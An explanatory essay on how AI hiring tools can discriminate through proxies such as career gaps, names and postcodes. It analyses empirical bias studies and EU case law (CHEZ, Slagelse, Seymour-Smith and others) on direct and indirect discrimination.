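In 6 of 120 tests, gender had a significant effect that did not pass through the other details, but an opposite effect through those details cancelled it out. A company that compared only overall scores for men and women would have found nothing wrong.

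Some researchers try to remove the characteristic from inside the model. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns of internal activity that distinguish male from female and Black from White candidates, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, usually below 1, and also worked when a historically Black college, rather than a name, indicated the candidate's race. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

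### A working tool in Denmark

European data on tools in use are scarce. The best come from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has first shown them 100 candidates, whom they may ignore. The search results hide names, photographs, dates of birth and sex. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Where people had not stated their sex, the researchers inferred it from first names.

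| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of selection relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.854 |

A figure of 1 would mean equal chances. Kaya and Bogers think the recommender may have learned from the years when recruiters saw names and photographs. That would be the mechanism in the scoring formula above. They do not identify which CV features were responsible.

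The figures compare women and men across all the CVs online, whatever their qualifications, so part of the gap may reflect the kinds of vacancies on offer. But the gap persisted within occupations. Women had the advantage in only 13 of 87 job categories, and among people with electricians' CVs, for example, women were 0.59 times as likely as men to hear from a recruiter. Recruiters also decided when to look at the suggestions, so the better result for the combination may partly reflect the vacancies for which they did so.

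### Three kinds of proxy

Some features in these studies follow a listed ground more closely than others, and how closely a feature does so will largely decide whether an applicant can plead direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or neither.

| Kind of proxy | Examples | How a tester can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost coincides with a listed ground | A women's college; "Mrs" before a name; volunteering at a mosque | Read the features or the CV |
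| Loosely associated with a listed ground | Career gap; postcode; commuting distance; assertive wording; *Fachkraft* | Compare how often each group has the feature |
| Tied to no known group | A letter in a house number; a bookshelf in a video; Ana's browser and typing data | Change the feature and score the application again |

Even a close proxy may match a group in only one direction. Nearly everyone who attended a women's college is a woman, but most women never attended one. In Ana's round, the career gap matches women only loosely in both directions, since a third of the people with a gap are men and half of the women have none.

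Two of the examples in the last row come from Capasso and colleagues. A Dutch insurer charged customers more if their house number contained a letter, and reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found that a video interview tool gave different results when a bookshelf stood in the background. Which row a feature belongs in depends on what people know at the time. If house numbers with letters turn out to be more common in poor or immigrant neighbourhoods, that feature would belong in the row above.

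A model can also combine weak proxies into a strong one. In the Singapore study, one model guessed a candidate's sex no better than chance when given only the languages on the CV. Adding activities raised its accuracy from 0.47 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding volunteering raised it to 0.86, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98. Someone who checked each line of the CV separately could miss the combined effect.

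### From the laboratory to a company's own tool

None of these experiments tested the effect of a career gap, the feature that kept Ana from getting an interview. The name tests used American and Japanese material, the test of languages and hobbies used Singaporean material, and the models tested may differ from the one in a vendor's product. Even the same model might behave differently in a product, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding a few paragraphs about the employer changed how models behaved.

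The CVs are also artificial. Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped hobbies to test whether a model would react at all, and they warn that the gaps they found do not show how common discrimination is in real hiring. The harm a proxy does depends on how many applicants have it and where the employer sets the cut-off. If the cut-off were 70, for example, losing 5 points would exclude someone who would otherwise have scored 71 but not someone who would have scored 90. In Denmark, recruiters' own choices also affected the result.

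Data from a working tool avoid most of these problems, but real applicants differ in many ways at once, so the Danish figures show a disparity without identifying its cause. The laboratory tests can isolate causes, but the systems tested may not be the ones in use. Both report averages over thousands of people, so neither can show how Ana's own application would score without the gap. She could test that herself only if she had access to the company's tool.

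## When use of a proxy counts as direct discrimination

The defences open to Ana's company depend on whether marking down a career gap counts as direct or indirect sex discrimination, so this classification often decides the case. It is hard to make because a proxy is by definition something other than the listed ground.

The Court of Justice can find direct discrimination even if the employer did not use the listed ground by name, and it has done so under two tests. Under the inextricable link test, the Court asks whether the criterion and the listed ground are so closely tied that using one amounts to using the other. Under what can be called the reason test, it asks whether the listed ground determined the decision to adopt the criterion.

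### The inextricable link

The link test began with *Dekker* (1990), in which a Dutch training centre refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker because she was pregnant. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. Everyone the criterion harmed was a woman, even though most women are not pregnant when they apply for a job.

In *Hay* (2013), the Court found direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation even though the rule also disadvantaged some opposite-sex couples. Frédéric Hay's employer, a French bank, gave staff extra leave and a bonus when they married. Mr Hay had instead entered a civil partnership with a man, at a time when same-sex couples could not marry in France. Opposite-sex couples in civil partnerships did not get these benefits either, but they could have married.

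A criterion can be directly discriminatory even if it excludes only part of the protected group. In *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021), a Polish hospital paid an allowance to disabled staff, but only if they handed in their disability certificates after a certain date. Staff whose disability the hospital already knew about could never qualify. The Court accepted that this could be direct discrimination, although the people who received the allowance were disabled too.

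Parviainen sorts the successful cases into three types: the criterion affects only members of the protected group, affects all of them, or completely excludes the group or a defined part of it. The table lists these cases alongside three in which the link was not established.

| Case | Criterion | Listed ground | Link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *Maruko* (2008) | Marriage, as a condition for a survivor's pension | Sexual orientation | Possible |
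| *Hay* (2013) | Marriage, as a condition for leave and a bonus | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021) | Date of handing in a disability certificate | Disability | Possible |
| *Müller* (2021) | Wearing large, conspicuous signs of belief | Religion or belief | Possible |
| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing any visible sign of belief | Religion or belief | No |
| *Bedi* (2018) | Entitlement to early retirement | Disability | No |
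| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |

*Jyske Finans* is the most discouraging of these cases for an applicant. Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1975, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. When he and his Danish-born partner applied for a car loan, the lender saw his birthplace on his driving licence and asked him, but not her, for a copy of his passport or residence permit. The Danish equality board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination, and a district court thought the discrimination was direct.

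The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the country-of-birth rule was neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. It was not direct discrimination because ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language and cultural background, so country of birth alone cannot establish it. The Court also refused to presume that each state has only one ethnic origin. The rule was not indirect discrimination because it applied to everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries, and so did not disadvantage any particular ethnic group.

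These rulings are not easy to reconcile. In both *Hay* and *Bedi* the criterion also harmed people outside the protected group, but the Court found a link in *Hay* and treated this harm as a reason against finding one in *Bedi*. In a single judgment, it distinguished two employers, WABE and Müller, by the size of the signs they banned. Parviainen reports that Tobler, a specialist in EU equality law, regards complete exclusion as the decisive feature. That view explains *Hay*, since no same-sex couple could marry, but not *Dekker*, where most women were unaffected.

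Parviainen suggests that judges ask what share of the people harmed belong to the protected group and what share of the group the criterion excludes. The closer either figure is to 100%, the more likely it is that the criterion is linked to the protected ground. She concedes that nobody can fix a threshold in advance, because the Court prefers to judge by context. According to her, Binns, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth would accept "a sufficient degree of correspondence", while Weerts and colleagues want the proxy and the ground to be at least highly associated.

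### The reason behind the criterion: *CHEZ*

The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ put its meters in one district of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, where customers could hardly read them. In other districts the meters hung below two metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Most people in the district with the high meters were Roma. Anelia Nikolova, who had a business there but was not Roma, complained of discrimination.

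In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had placed its meters out of easy reach in a mostly Roma district. Location did not coincide with ethnic origin, since other people also lived in the district and Roma who lived elsewhere had ordinary meters. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the practice would still be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. It was enough that ethnic origin "determined the decision to impose the treatment".

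The Court left the finding to the Bulgarian judge but pointed out several relevant facts. CHEZ had raised the meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other proceedings it had asserted that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, which could suggest that it relied on stereotypes. It offered no evidence of the tampering because it considered the problem common knowledge. For nearly 25 years it had treated every household in those districts as a suspect, whatever the household had done. If these facts raised a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its practice rested exclusively on objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin.

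Suppose CHEZ could prove that it chose the district only because its records showed many damaged meters. The criterion would be neutral on its face, and the practice could at most be indirect discrimination. Whether putting the meters on pylons is direct or indirect discrimination therefore depends on the company's reason for doing it. In *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, McCrudden asked whether the Court had reconceptualised the two kinds of discrimination. The Court at least made clear that an employer cannot avoid a finding of direct discrimination simply by choosing a criterion that also harms people outside the protected group.

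The ruling is less clear about mixed motives. The Bulgarian court had asked about treatment that resulted "in whole or in part" from ethnic origin, and the Court answered with the word "determined", which suggests that ethnic origin must have more than a marginal influence. But the Court also accepted that racial grounds can combine with others, and Farkas and O'Farrell, whom Parviainen cites, think it is enough for the listed ground to be one reason among many.

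### The Danish housing judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the reason test on 18 December 2025 in *Slagelse*, sitting as the Grand Chamber, its formation for important cases. Danish law requires plans to reduce public family housing to 40% of all homes in what it calls transformation areas. The proportion of "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" there has exceeded 50% for five years, according to the Court's press release on the case, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). An area must also meet at least two of four criteria concerning unemployment, education, criminal convictions and income, according to de Vries and Ganty's *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). An earlier version of the law called these places "hard ghettos".

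The Danish statistical office classifies every country outside the EU as non-Western, except for a short list that includes the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. Japan and Argentina are therefore non-Western. People born in Denmark can count as descendants, depending on their parents' birthplace and nationality.

The judgment covered two disputes. In Slagelse, a housing association decided to sell 136 family homes to a private buyer and terminated 17 leases. In Copenhagen, tenants challenged the ministry's approval of the plan for their estate. The Danish court asked whether the law discriminated directly or indirectly on grounds of ethnic origin.

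The first question was whether "non-Western" related to ethnic origin, since *Jyske Finans* suggested that it might not. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough by itself to establish ethnic origin. But both can count together with other factors, and the Danish definition combined a person's birthplace with the parents' birthplace and nationality. The category could cover many ethnic origins and still fall under the directive. Otherwise, the directive would lose its effect, because someone who excluded all foreigners would escape a ban that applied to someone who excluded only Bosnians.

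The Court then applied the reason test from *CHEZ*. The Danish judges must find out whether a consideration relating to ethnic origin determined the decision to treat these areas differently, and they may consult the law's preparatory documents. The presence of other residents does not rule this out. The comparison is with "vulnerable areas", which have similar social problems but no non-Western majority, and where tenants do not face the same plans. De Vries and Ganty read the judgment to mean that the higher risk of losing a lease is less favourable treatment even before any landlord acts on it.

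According to the operative part, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law is directly discriminatory if it is established that its adoption was based on the ethnic origin of the majority of the inhabitants and that it makes all inhabitants fare worse than those of comparable areas. De Vries and Ganty think this leaves the Danish court very little room for a different answer.

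The Court added that even if the Danish judges find no direct discrimination, the law could still be indirectly discriminatory if it disadvantages people from certain ethnic groups, which need not all share one origin. This removes the obstacle that defeated Mr Huskic's claim of indirect discrimination. Denmark's stated aim, successful integration, can be legitimate. But the judges must ask whether the plans pursue it consistently when similar areas are not subject to them, whether milder measures would work as well, and whether the harm of losing a home is disproportionate to the aim.

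De Vries and Ganty find this second part confusing, and their objection is convincing. A Danish court would reach that part mainly by deciding that the "non-Western" criterion has nothing to do with ethnic origin, and would then struggle to say which ethnic groups the criterion disadvantages. They also criticise the Court for keeping the rule that a single characteristic can never indicate ethnic origin. In practice, a prejudiced person often needs only one feature, such as a surname or skin colour, to discriminate.

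Under the link test, a hiring tool that combines several criteria may be easier to challenge than one that uses a single criterion, if somebody can identify the combination. A tool that only takes off points for a foreign birthplace resembles the lender's check in *Jyske Finans*, while one that combines birthplace, languages and place of schooling looks more like the Danish definition.

### People outside the protected group

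Ms Nikolova could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma. The Court reasoned that the directive protects people based on the ground of discrimination, not their membership of a category, so it covers anyone who suffers the less favourable treatment alongside the targeted group. De Vries and Ganty see the same idea in *Slagelse*, where a tenant with Danish parents and a tenant born in Somalia face the same risk of losing their homes.

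The idea goes back to *Coleman* (2008), which concerned a closer association. Sharon Coleman was not disabled, but she was the main carer of her disabled child. The Court held that the ban on direct disability discrimination protected her from worse treatment because of her child's disability.

In *Bervidi* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of G.L., an Italian underground station operator who cared for her disabled son. He had to follow a care programme at a fixed time in the afternoon, while station operators worked rotating shifts. Her employer provisionally gave her a fixed workplace and better hours, but refused to make the arrangement permanent. She sued and lost in two courts. She objected to a working pattern that was the same for everyone but harder for her. Nobody had treated her worse because of her son, so *Coleman* did not clearly help her.

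In Case C-38/24, the Court of Justice held that the principle of non-discrimination in Article 21(1) of the Charter, to which Directive 2000/78 gives concrete form, "also covers indirect discrimination 'by association'" on grounds of disability (FRA, *CJEU Case C-38/24 / Judgment*). The law firm Plesner's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association* adds that employers may have to adapt working conditions for employees who care for a disabled person.

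In Ana's round, an applicant whose career gap came from caring for a disabled child can now argue that the penalty indirectly discriminates on grounds of disability, even though she is not disabled herself. The 100 men with a gap might rely on *CHEZ* to argue that they suffered sex discrimination alongside the women if the penalty exists because somebody wanted fewer women or marked women down. The Court has not yet applied that reasoning to Directive 2006/54, but its argument about grounds and categories fits sex as well as ethnic origin.

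### Software and the two tests

Most legal writers expected algorithmic discrimination to be treated as indirect discrimination. Gerards and Xenidis (2021), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, called direct discrimination "an uneasy fit" because it is difficult to trace a difference in treatment to a listed ground inside an opaque system. Indirect discrimination fits better because it concerns effects, but they warned that it could become a "refuge", letting employers offer open-ended justifications in cases that would otherwise allow only narrow ones.

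Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth challenged this view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). Parviainen reports that they draw mostly on British case law to distinguish two forms of direct discrimination. In the first, a rule is inherently discriminatory because it uses a perfect proxy. In the second, the proxy is imperfect, but the listed ground played a part in the "mental or machine processes" behind the decision, even unconsciously and even if it was not the main cause. They admit that the boundary remains unclear.

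Campbell and Smith, also writing mainly about British law, ask whether a person's protected characteristic entered into or shaped the discriminator's reasoning. This can happen when an employer considers the characteristic in choosing a rule that never mentions it, or when a recruiter's stereotypes influence an assessment without her noticing. One objection is that this test brings back a requirement of intention, which EU law does not impose. Campbell and Smith answer that reasoning differs from intention. The recruiter, for example, reasons from a stereotype without wanting to exclude anyone.

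Parviainen applies both tests to recruitment. For the link test, she finds the cases on complete exclusion most promising, because they allow for proxies that harm only part of the protected group and some people outside it. For the reason test, she gives the example of auditors who find that a tool favours certain features because men dominated the records of successful employees. Applicants could then argue that sex affected the rules the tool uses. But as Kelly-Lyth points out, someone has to check that the pattern comes from prejudice and not from a real difference in performance.

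The reason test is also hard to apply to software. In *CHEZ*, the company's managers decided where to hang meters, but the reason for a trained model's weight may lie with recruiters who left years ago or with the vendor's choice of data. The Court has not ruled on whether those recruiters' prejudice counts as the reason of the company that uses the tool today. The best textual argument for applicants is that *CHEZ* covers practices "introduced and/or maintained" for reasons relating to the protected ground. A company that learns from an audit where a penalty came from, and keeps it, has itself decided to maintain it.

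Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, argues that machine learning rests on correlations, while direct discrimination requires a causal link. She concludes that courts should read the protected grounds as descriptions of how society produces disadvantage, instead of looking for an essence of sex or ethnicity that a proxy must match. A career gap caused by unpaid care could then belong to the ground of sex, because society assigns that care mostly to women. The Court has not gone that far, and in *Slagelse* it did not take up its Advocate General's invitation to describe ethnic origin expressly as a social construct.

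### A name, a word, a postcode and a gap

A tool that marks down typically female first names is easy to classify as direct discrimination. Each name belongs to few women, but practically everyone the tool harms is a woman, as in *Dekker*. A bonus for a male name is harder to classify. Parviainen discusses an audit of a CV tool that found it gave weight to the name Jared and to having played high school lacrosse. She considers "Jared" inextricably linked to sex because it excludes nearly 100% of women.

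That may be right, since only men can gain from the bonus. But suppose that three of the 600 men in Ana's round are called Jared. All 400 women and the other 597 men then miss the bonus, and an employer can say that it treated women like almost every man. In *Hay*, the opposite-sex couples could have chosen to marry, but the 597 men have no comparable way to get the bonus. The case for treating lacrosse as direct discrimination is weaker still, because some women play it and most men do not, and Parviainen doubts that the link test would cover it.

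Names also suggest ethnic origin. The rule against relying on a single characteristic makes the link test hard to meet for names, so an applicant has a better case if they show that their assumed origin was the reason for the lower score. The claimant need not be a woman or come from a minority, since the bias in recent audits often favoured those groups.

Parviainen imagines a tool that discards every CV containing the word "maternity". The claim fails the strictest version of the link test if one male applicant's CV mentions work on a maternity ward. It also fails the version based on *Maruko*, because most mothers do not mention maternity in a CV. A court might still accept that the word excludes a defined part of the protected group, and the reason test could help if the tool learned to avoid the word from decisions that kept mothers out. If the CV mentions maternity leave, the applicant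 needs neither test, because Directive 2006/54 treats less favourable treatment related to such leave as sex discrimination.

Few postcodes match an ethnic group closely enough to meet the link test, but the reason test suits them well because *CHEZ* concerned a district. Cox (2015), a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, expected that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods could use the ruling whenever worse treatment follows the ethnic make-up of districts. If recruiters rejected people from one part of town because of who lived there, and a tool learned the pattern from their decisions, an applicant from that area has a plausible claim of direct discrimination, whatever her own ethnic origin. If the company scores postcodes just to estimate commuting time, she can claim only indirect discrimination.

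After *CHEZ*, the Dutch authority in the Dazure case could no longer rule out direct discrimination merely because the insurer asked for a postcode rather than ethnicity. Dazure could probably still have shown, however, that it was interested in life expectancy.

The penalty for Ana's career gap fails the link test. Two thirds of the applicants who lose points for a gap are women (200 of 300). The penalty affects half of all women (200 of 400) and a sixth of the men (100 of 600). These large differences matter for indirect discrimination, but neither the share of penalised applicants who are women nor the share of women who are penalised is near 100%. The penalty is not confined to women, and it does not exclude them as a group because 200 women have no gap.

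Under the reason test, whether the 5-point penalty is direct discrimination depends on where the tool learned it. If the tool learned it from the recruiters who marked women down, sex explains the penalty, since unbiased marks would have given a CV gap no weight. If the tool learned it from recruiters who disliked gaps in anyone's CV, the discrimination is indirect at most.

Ana's comparator would be an applicant with the same experience and no gap, who scores 71. The company would reply that it treated her like a man with the same experience and a gap, since both score 66. But in *CHEZ* the Court compared everyone in the district with the electricity company's other customers in town, not Roma in the district with their non-Roma neighbours.

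| Feature | Inextricable link | Listed ground as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typically female first name | Yes, with sex | Usually yes |
| Bonus for "Jared" | Arguable | If the tool learned it from a preference for men |
| The word "maternity" | Doubtful, unless it refers to maternity leave | If the tool learned it from decisions against mothers |
| Postcode | Rarely | If the residents' origin explains the penalty |
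| Ana's career gap | No | If marks biased against women produced the penalty |

### A proxy that nobody can read

A court cannot compare a criterion with a listed ground unless someone can identify the criterion. Parviainen gives the example of a tool that combines eye movements, background noise, browser version and the time taken to complete a video interview. No applicant could recognise this combination as a proxy, and she concludes that the link test cannot work in such cases.

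In the successful cases, the Court relied on general facts about the criterion, such as that only women become pregnant or that same-sex couples could not marry. One can measure a proxy without understanding it by changing the feature, scoring all the applications again, and counting how many of those who lost points were women. A result of 98% would look as strong as the figure for pregnancy, but a percentage from one company's applicants may be accidental. In a complex model, the same feature may also count against one applicant and in favour of the next, so there may be no single criterion that the percentage describes.

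The reason test does not require the applicant to identify the criterion. Parviainen suggests that it might be enough to show that a model treats a protected group worse and learned from real-world data, which presumably reflects past prejudice. She admits that this is broader than the Court's requirement that the protected ground determined the decision. It seems too broad, because almost every model learns from such data. In practice, any unequal result would count as direct discrimination unless the employer could disprove it.

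An applicant would have better, more specific evidence if an expert neutralised sex inside the employer's own model, as Karvonen and Marks did with the models they tested, and the gap between men and women largely disappeared. She could then argue that sex determined her score, without naming any feature of her CV. Even this argument would fail for Ana's browser and typing data, because nobody has connected them with any listed ground.

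### How far the listed grounds can stretch

Applicants have less need to rely on an unlisted ground when a listed one covers more proxies. After *CHEZ*, a person marked down for her address may be able to plead ethnic origin without arguing that place of residence deserves its own protection. After *Slagelse*, a tool that penalises signs of foreignness in general can fall under the same ground. After *Bervidi*, a carer can rely on disability. These applicants avoid the disputes over the words "such as" in Article 21 and over the scope of EU law, and if the discrimination is direct, the employer can rely only on the narrow exceptions.

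The general principle contributes to this result. In *CHEZ* the Court reasoned that the race directive expresses the principle of equality, so its scope must not be read restrictively, and relied on this to protect Ms Nikolova. In *Bervidi* it relied on Article 21 in a similar way. But in *Chacón Navas* it refused to use the principle to add sickness to the list of protected grounds. So far the principle has helped applicants more by widening the grounds the legislature chose than by adding new ones.

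This widening has limits. If every criterion associated with sex counted as direct discrimination, an employer could not ask for long experience or physical strength without proving an occupational requirement. Courts therefore have good reason to leave loosely associated proxies to the rules on indirect discrimination, under which the employer can try to justify the criterion. No reading of ethnic origin or sex will help an applicant who loses points only because her neighbourhood is poor, and not because of its residents' origin, or one who loses points only because the model gives her typing pattern a low score.

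## Indirect discrimination, justification and groups without a name

Unless Ana can show that prejudice against women produced the 5-point penalty for her career gap, she has to argue indirect discrimination. She must show that a neutral rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, and the company may then try to justify the rule. Judges have a lot of discretion at both stages. Given the figures from Ana's round, the outcome depends largely on which rule she challenges and which applicants the court compares.

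### How large a gap must be

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour-Smith* (1999). British workers could claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years with an employer. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, who lost their jobs after 15 months, argued that fewer women than men met this condition. The Court said that the best method is to compare the share of men who can meet the condition with the share of women who can. Counting the people affected is not enough, because those numbers also depend on how many men and women have jobs.

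In 1985, when the condition took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The claimants argued that anything more than a minimal difference should be enough if the statistics were reliable. The British government wanted to require a marked difference, and the European Commission a statistically significant one. The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women could comply, but set no numerical threshold. It said that the 1985 figures did not appear to show such a gap, but that a smaller one might be enough if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. In 2000 the House of Lords, which had referred the case, decided by three votes to two that the condition affected women considerably more, but it accepted the government's justification.

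*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) collects the phrases the Court has used in cases before and after *Seymour-Smith*, such as "far more" and "almost exclusively women", and finds hardly any figures. In the cases that did give one, women made up between 80% and 89% of the people harmed. Advocate General Philippe Léger thought that 60% would probably not be enough. Wachter and colleagues regard the vagueness as deliberate. It lets national judges take account of the kind of harm, the size of the group and any long history of disadvantage. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's rate.

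In *CHEZ* the Court also said that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or especially significant, as long as it falls on people of the protected group in particular. That is hard to reconcile with the word "considerably", so national courts have to choose which to emphasise.

In Ana's round the company invited 32 of 400 women (8%) and 64 of 600 men (10.7%). The women's rate is 0.75 of the men's, which would fail the American four-fifths rule of thumb. But the difference is only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 in *Seymour-Smith*, and the rejection rates (92% and 89.3%) are almost the same. When few people succeed, a disparity can look large as a ratio and small as a difference, and the Court has not said which measure to prefer.

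The company can also argue that the difference arose by chance. Even if sex had nothing to do with the invitations, a difference at least this large between men and women would turn up in about one round in six. *Seymour-Smith* requires statistics that cover enough people and do not reflect a purely fortuitous result. Four rounds of the same size with the same rates would reduce the probability of a chance result this large to about one in 200, and would also look like the persistent disparity the Court described. An employer that uses the same tool for every vacancy will soon have such a record.

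### The whole ranking or the career gap

Ana can challenge the gap penalty without challenging the whole ranking. Half of the women lose points for a gap, compared with a sixth of the men, and chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. In *Jørgensen* (2000), a dispute about Danish rules for specialist doctors, the Court asked for a separate assessment of each key condition that has its own criteria and affects many people, according to a summary on the case-law database Lexploria. The company could object that a weight in a formula is only part of one score. This objection is weak if anyone can read the weight from the formula, but stronger for a model in which the effect of a gap varies between applicants.

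The company's best reply is that men and women with the same career history did equally well.

| What is compared | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Invited, all applicants | 8% | 10.7% |
| Invited, applicants with a gap | 4% | 4% |
| Invited, applicants without a gap | 12% | 12% |
| Lose points for a gap, all applicants | 50% | 16.7% |

The middle rows illustrate what Wachter and colleagues call conditional demographic disparity. The simple version compares women's share of the rejected applicants with their share of the invited ones. In Ana's round, women are 40.7% of the rejected and 33.3% of the invited, so there is a disparity. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute. Among applicants with a gap, women are 66.7% of both the rejected and the invited, and among those without one they are 28.6% of both, so the disparity disappears.

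They propose the measure as baseline evidence of how large a disparity is, and leave the verdict to judges. They also warn that searching every combination of attributes will turn up apparent bias by chance alone.

They mainly criticise a cruder test that they find in much of the case law. Under this test, the protected group must make up most of the people harmed, which works badly for minorities. Suppose a firm with 100 white and 10 Black employees disadvantages all ten Black employees. It could defeat a claim under this test by disadvantaging ten white employees as well, since Black employees would then be only half of those harmed. Ana's claim would also fail the test if she challenged the whole ranking, because most rejected applicants are men. It would meet the test if she challenged the penalty, because two thirds of the people who lose points are women, although that share is still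 below the figures in the Court's cases.

It is difficult to choose which attributes to hold constant. If Ana challenges the penalty for a gap, comparing women who have a gap with men who have one does not answer her claim, because any rule looks neutral among people it treats alike. In *Seymour-Smith*, men and women with less than two years' service were equally unprotected, and nobody thought this settled the case. It makes more sense to hold constant something nobody disputes, such as a licence that the job legally requires. The conditional figures are still useful to the company because they indicate that the gap, or something that goes with it, accounts for the whole difference in invitations, which helps it deny that its tool reacted to other signs of sex. Ana can also use them to identify which criterion to challenge.

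The same problem can arise earlier, when the court decides whose figures count. In principle, this depends on whom the disputed rule covers. Wachter and colleagues report that the Court rejected figures for Berlin alone when the rule applied throughout Germany. For an online job advertisement, they see at least three possible groups: everyone it could reach, the people who applied, and the qualified applicants. A screening tool acts on the people who applied, so they are the natural group to use in Ana's case. If the figures cover only qualified applicants, and the company defines "qualified" as having worked without a break, every applicant with a gap is excluded and the disparity disappears from the figures.

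### Whether accurate prediction is a justification

If the court accepts that the penalty disadvantages women, the company must show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Bilka* (1986), where a department store kept part-time staff out of its pension scheme, the Court required the exclusion to meet a real business need and to be suitable and necessary for that purpose. Choosing people who will do the job well is plainly a legitimate aim, so the argument will be about whether the penalty is an appropriate and necessary way to do it.

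In *Cadman* (2006), an equal pay case, the Court accepted that an employer may generally reward length of service without proving its value for each job, because experience usually helps people work better. The employer has to prove it for a particular job only if the worker raises serious doubts. Ana's company already awards two points for every year of experience, so it needs a separate reason to justify the additional gap penalty.

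That reason would probably be accuracy. Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, quotes the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who holds that the proportionality test can allow a factor associated with desirable traits, even if it works against a protected group. This seems right as a general statement. Employers have always used imperfect predictors, and a tool that cannot predict anything would fail the suitability test.

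Here, however, accuracy means accuracy at predicting the old recruiters' marks. If those marks took 13 points off every woman, adding the gap to the formula does improve the predictions, but only by copying the recruiters' prejudice more closely, because the gap recovers about an eighth of the variation in marks that the sex penalty caused. To justify penalising the gap, the company would need other evidence, for example that people with a gap later did worse on some measure of work that did not depend on the same recruiters. In *Seymour-Smith* the Court said that "mere generalisations" about encouraging recruitment did not justify the two-year rule. It was speaking of governments, which have broad discretion in social policy, and a private employer can hardly expect an easier test.

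Even if the company has such evidence, it must show that the penalty is necessary. *Kalliri* (2017) shows how an employer can fail to do so when there is an alternative. Greece required everyone entering its police academy to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court accepted the aim of an effective police force, but noted that tests of physical ability could serve it with less disadvantage to women.

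Software makes this kind of argument easier in one respect, because developers can often train several models that predict about equally well but choose different people. If a version without the gap predicts job performance just as well, the penalty is unnecessary. The answer is less clear if the alternative is slightly worse. An employer could argue that it need not accept any loss of quality, while an applicant could argue that avoiding a tiny loss cannot justify a penalty that falls on half of all women. The Court has not ruled on how judges should weigh the loss against the penalty.

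Employers may also object to the cost of looking for a better model. In *INPS*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) considered costs in a case about an Italian benefit for people on low incomes. Italy paid it only to people who had lived there for ten years, which mainly excluded foreigners, including people with international protection. The Court held that administrative and financial costs could not justify this rule, since paying the benefit costs the same whoever receives it. An employer would have a somewhat stronger argument because developing and testing a second model costs extra, but the expense is trivial if the company only has to leave one feature out of a formula.

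### Deliveroo and later rulings

In December 2020 the Bologna District Court applied these rules to an algorithm. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, ranked its riders by reliability (whether they turned up for booked sessions) and by availability at peak hours. Riders with better scores could choose sessions before the others. A rider who missed a session or cancelled too late lost points whatever the reason, including illness, childcare or a strike.

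The court held that the ranking discriminated indirectly on grounds related to trade union activity, because it treated different situations alike and so put riders who joined a strike at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo already excused absences for a few reasons, such as a fault in its platform, so its system could take the reason for an absence into account when the company wanted it to. This is close to the argument from alternatives in *Kalliri*. Ana could likewise argue that her company could ignore gaps, or at least those caused by childcare, although asking applicants about their children would create a new risk of discrimination.

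The ruling is less helpful on protected grounds. Italian law protects personal beliefs, and the Italian court counted union activity among them. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), the Court of Justice said that "religion or belief" in Directive 2000/78 does not cover trade union beliefs. A rider in another Member State would therefore need a national statute that protects union activity.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice considered automated screening of air passengers' data. It relied on Article 21 of the Charter, although the questions put to it did not concern discrimination. The software's criteria must not use characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, and even neutral criteria must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Staff must also review every match individually. The ruling binds public authorities under a specific directive,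 so it does not settle employers' duties to applicants, but it leaves little doubt that software can discriminate indirectly.

The case closest to recruitment is from the Netherlands. In a non-binding opinion of February 2025, the country's equality authority, the Institute for Human Rights, found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex through the way its algorithm distributed job advertisements on Facebook. The algorithm showed advertisements for typically female jobs mostly to women and those for typically male jobs mostly to men.

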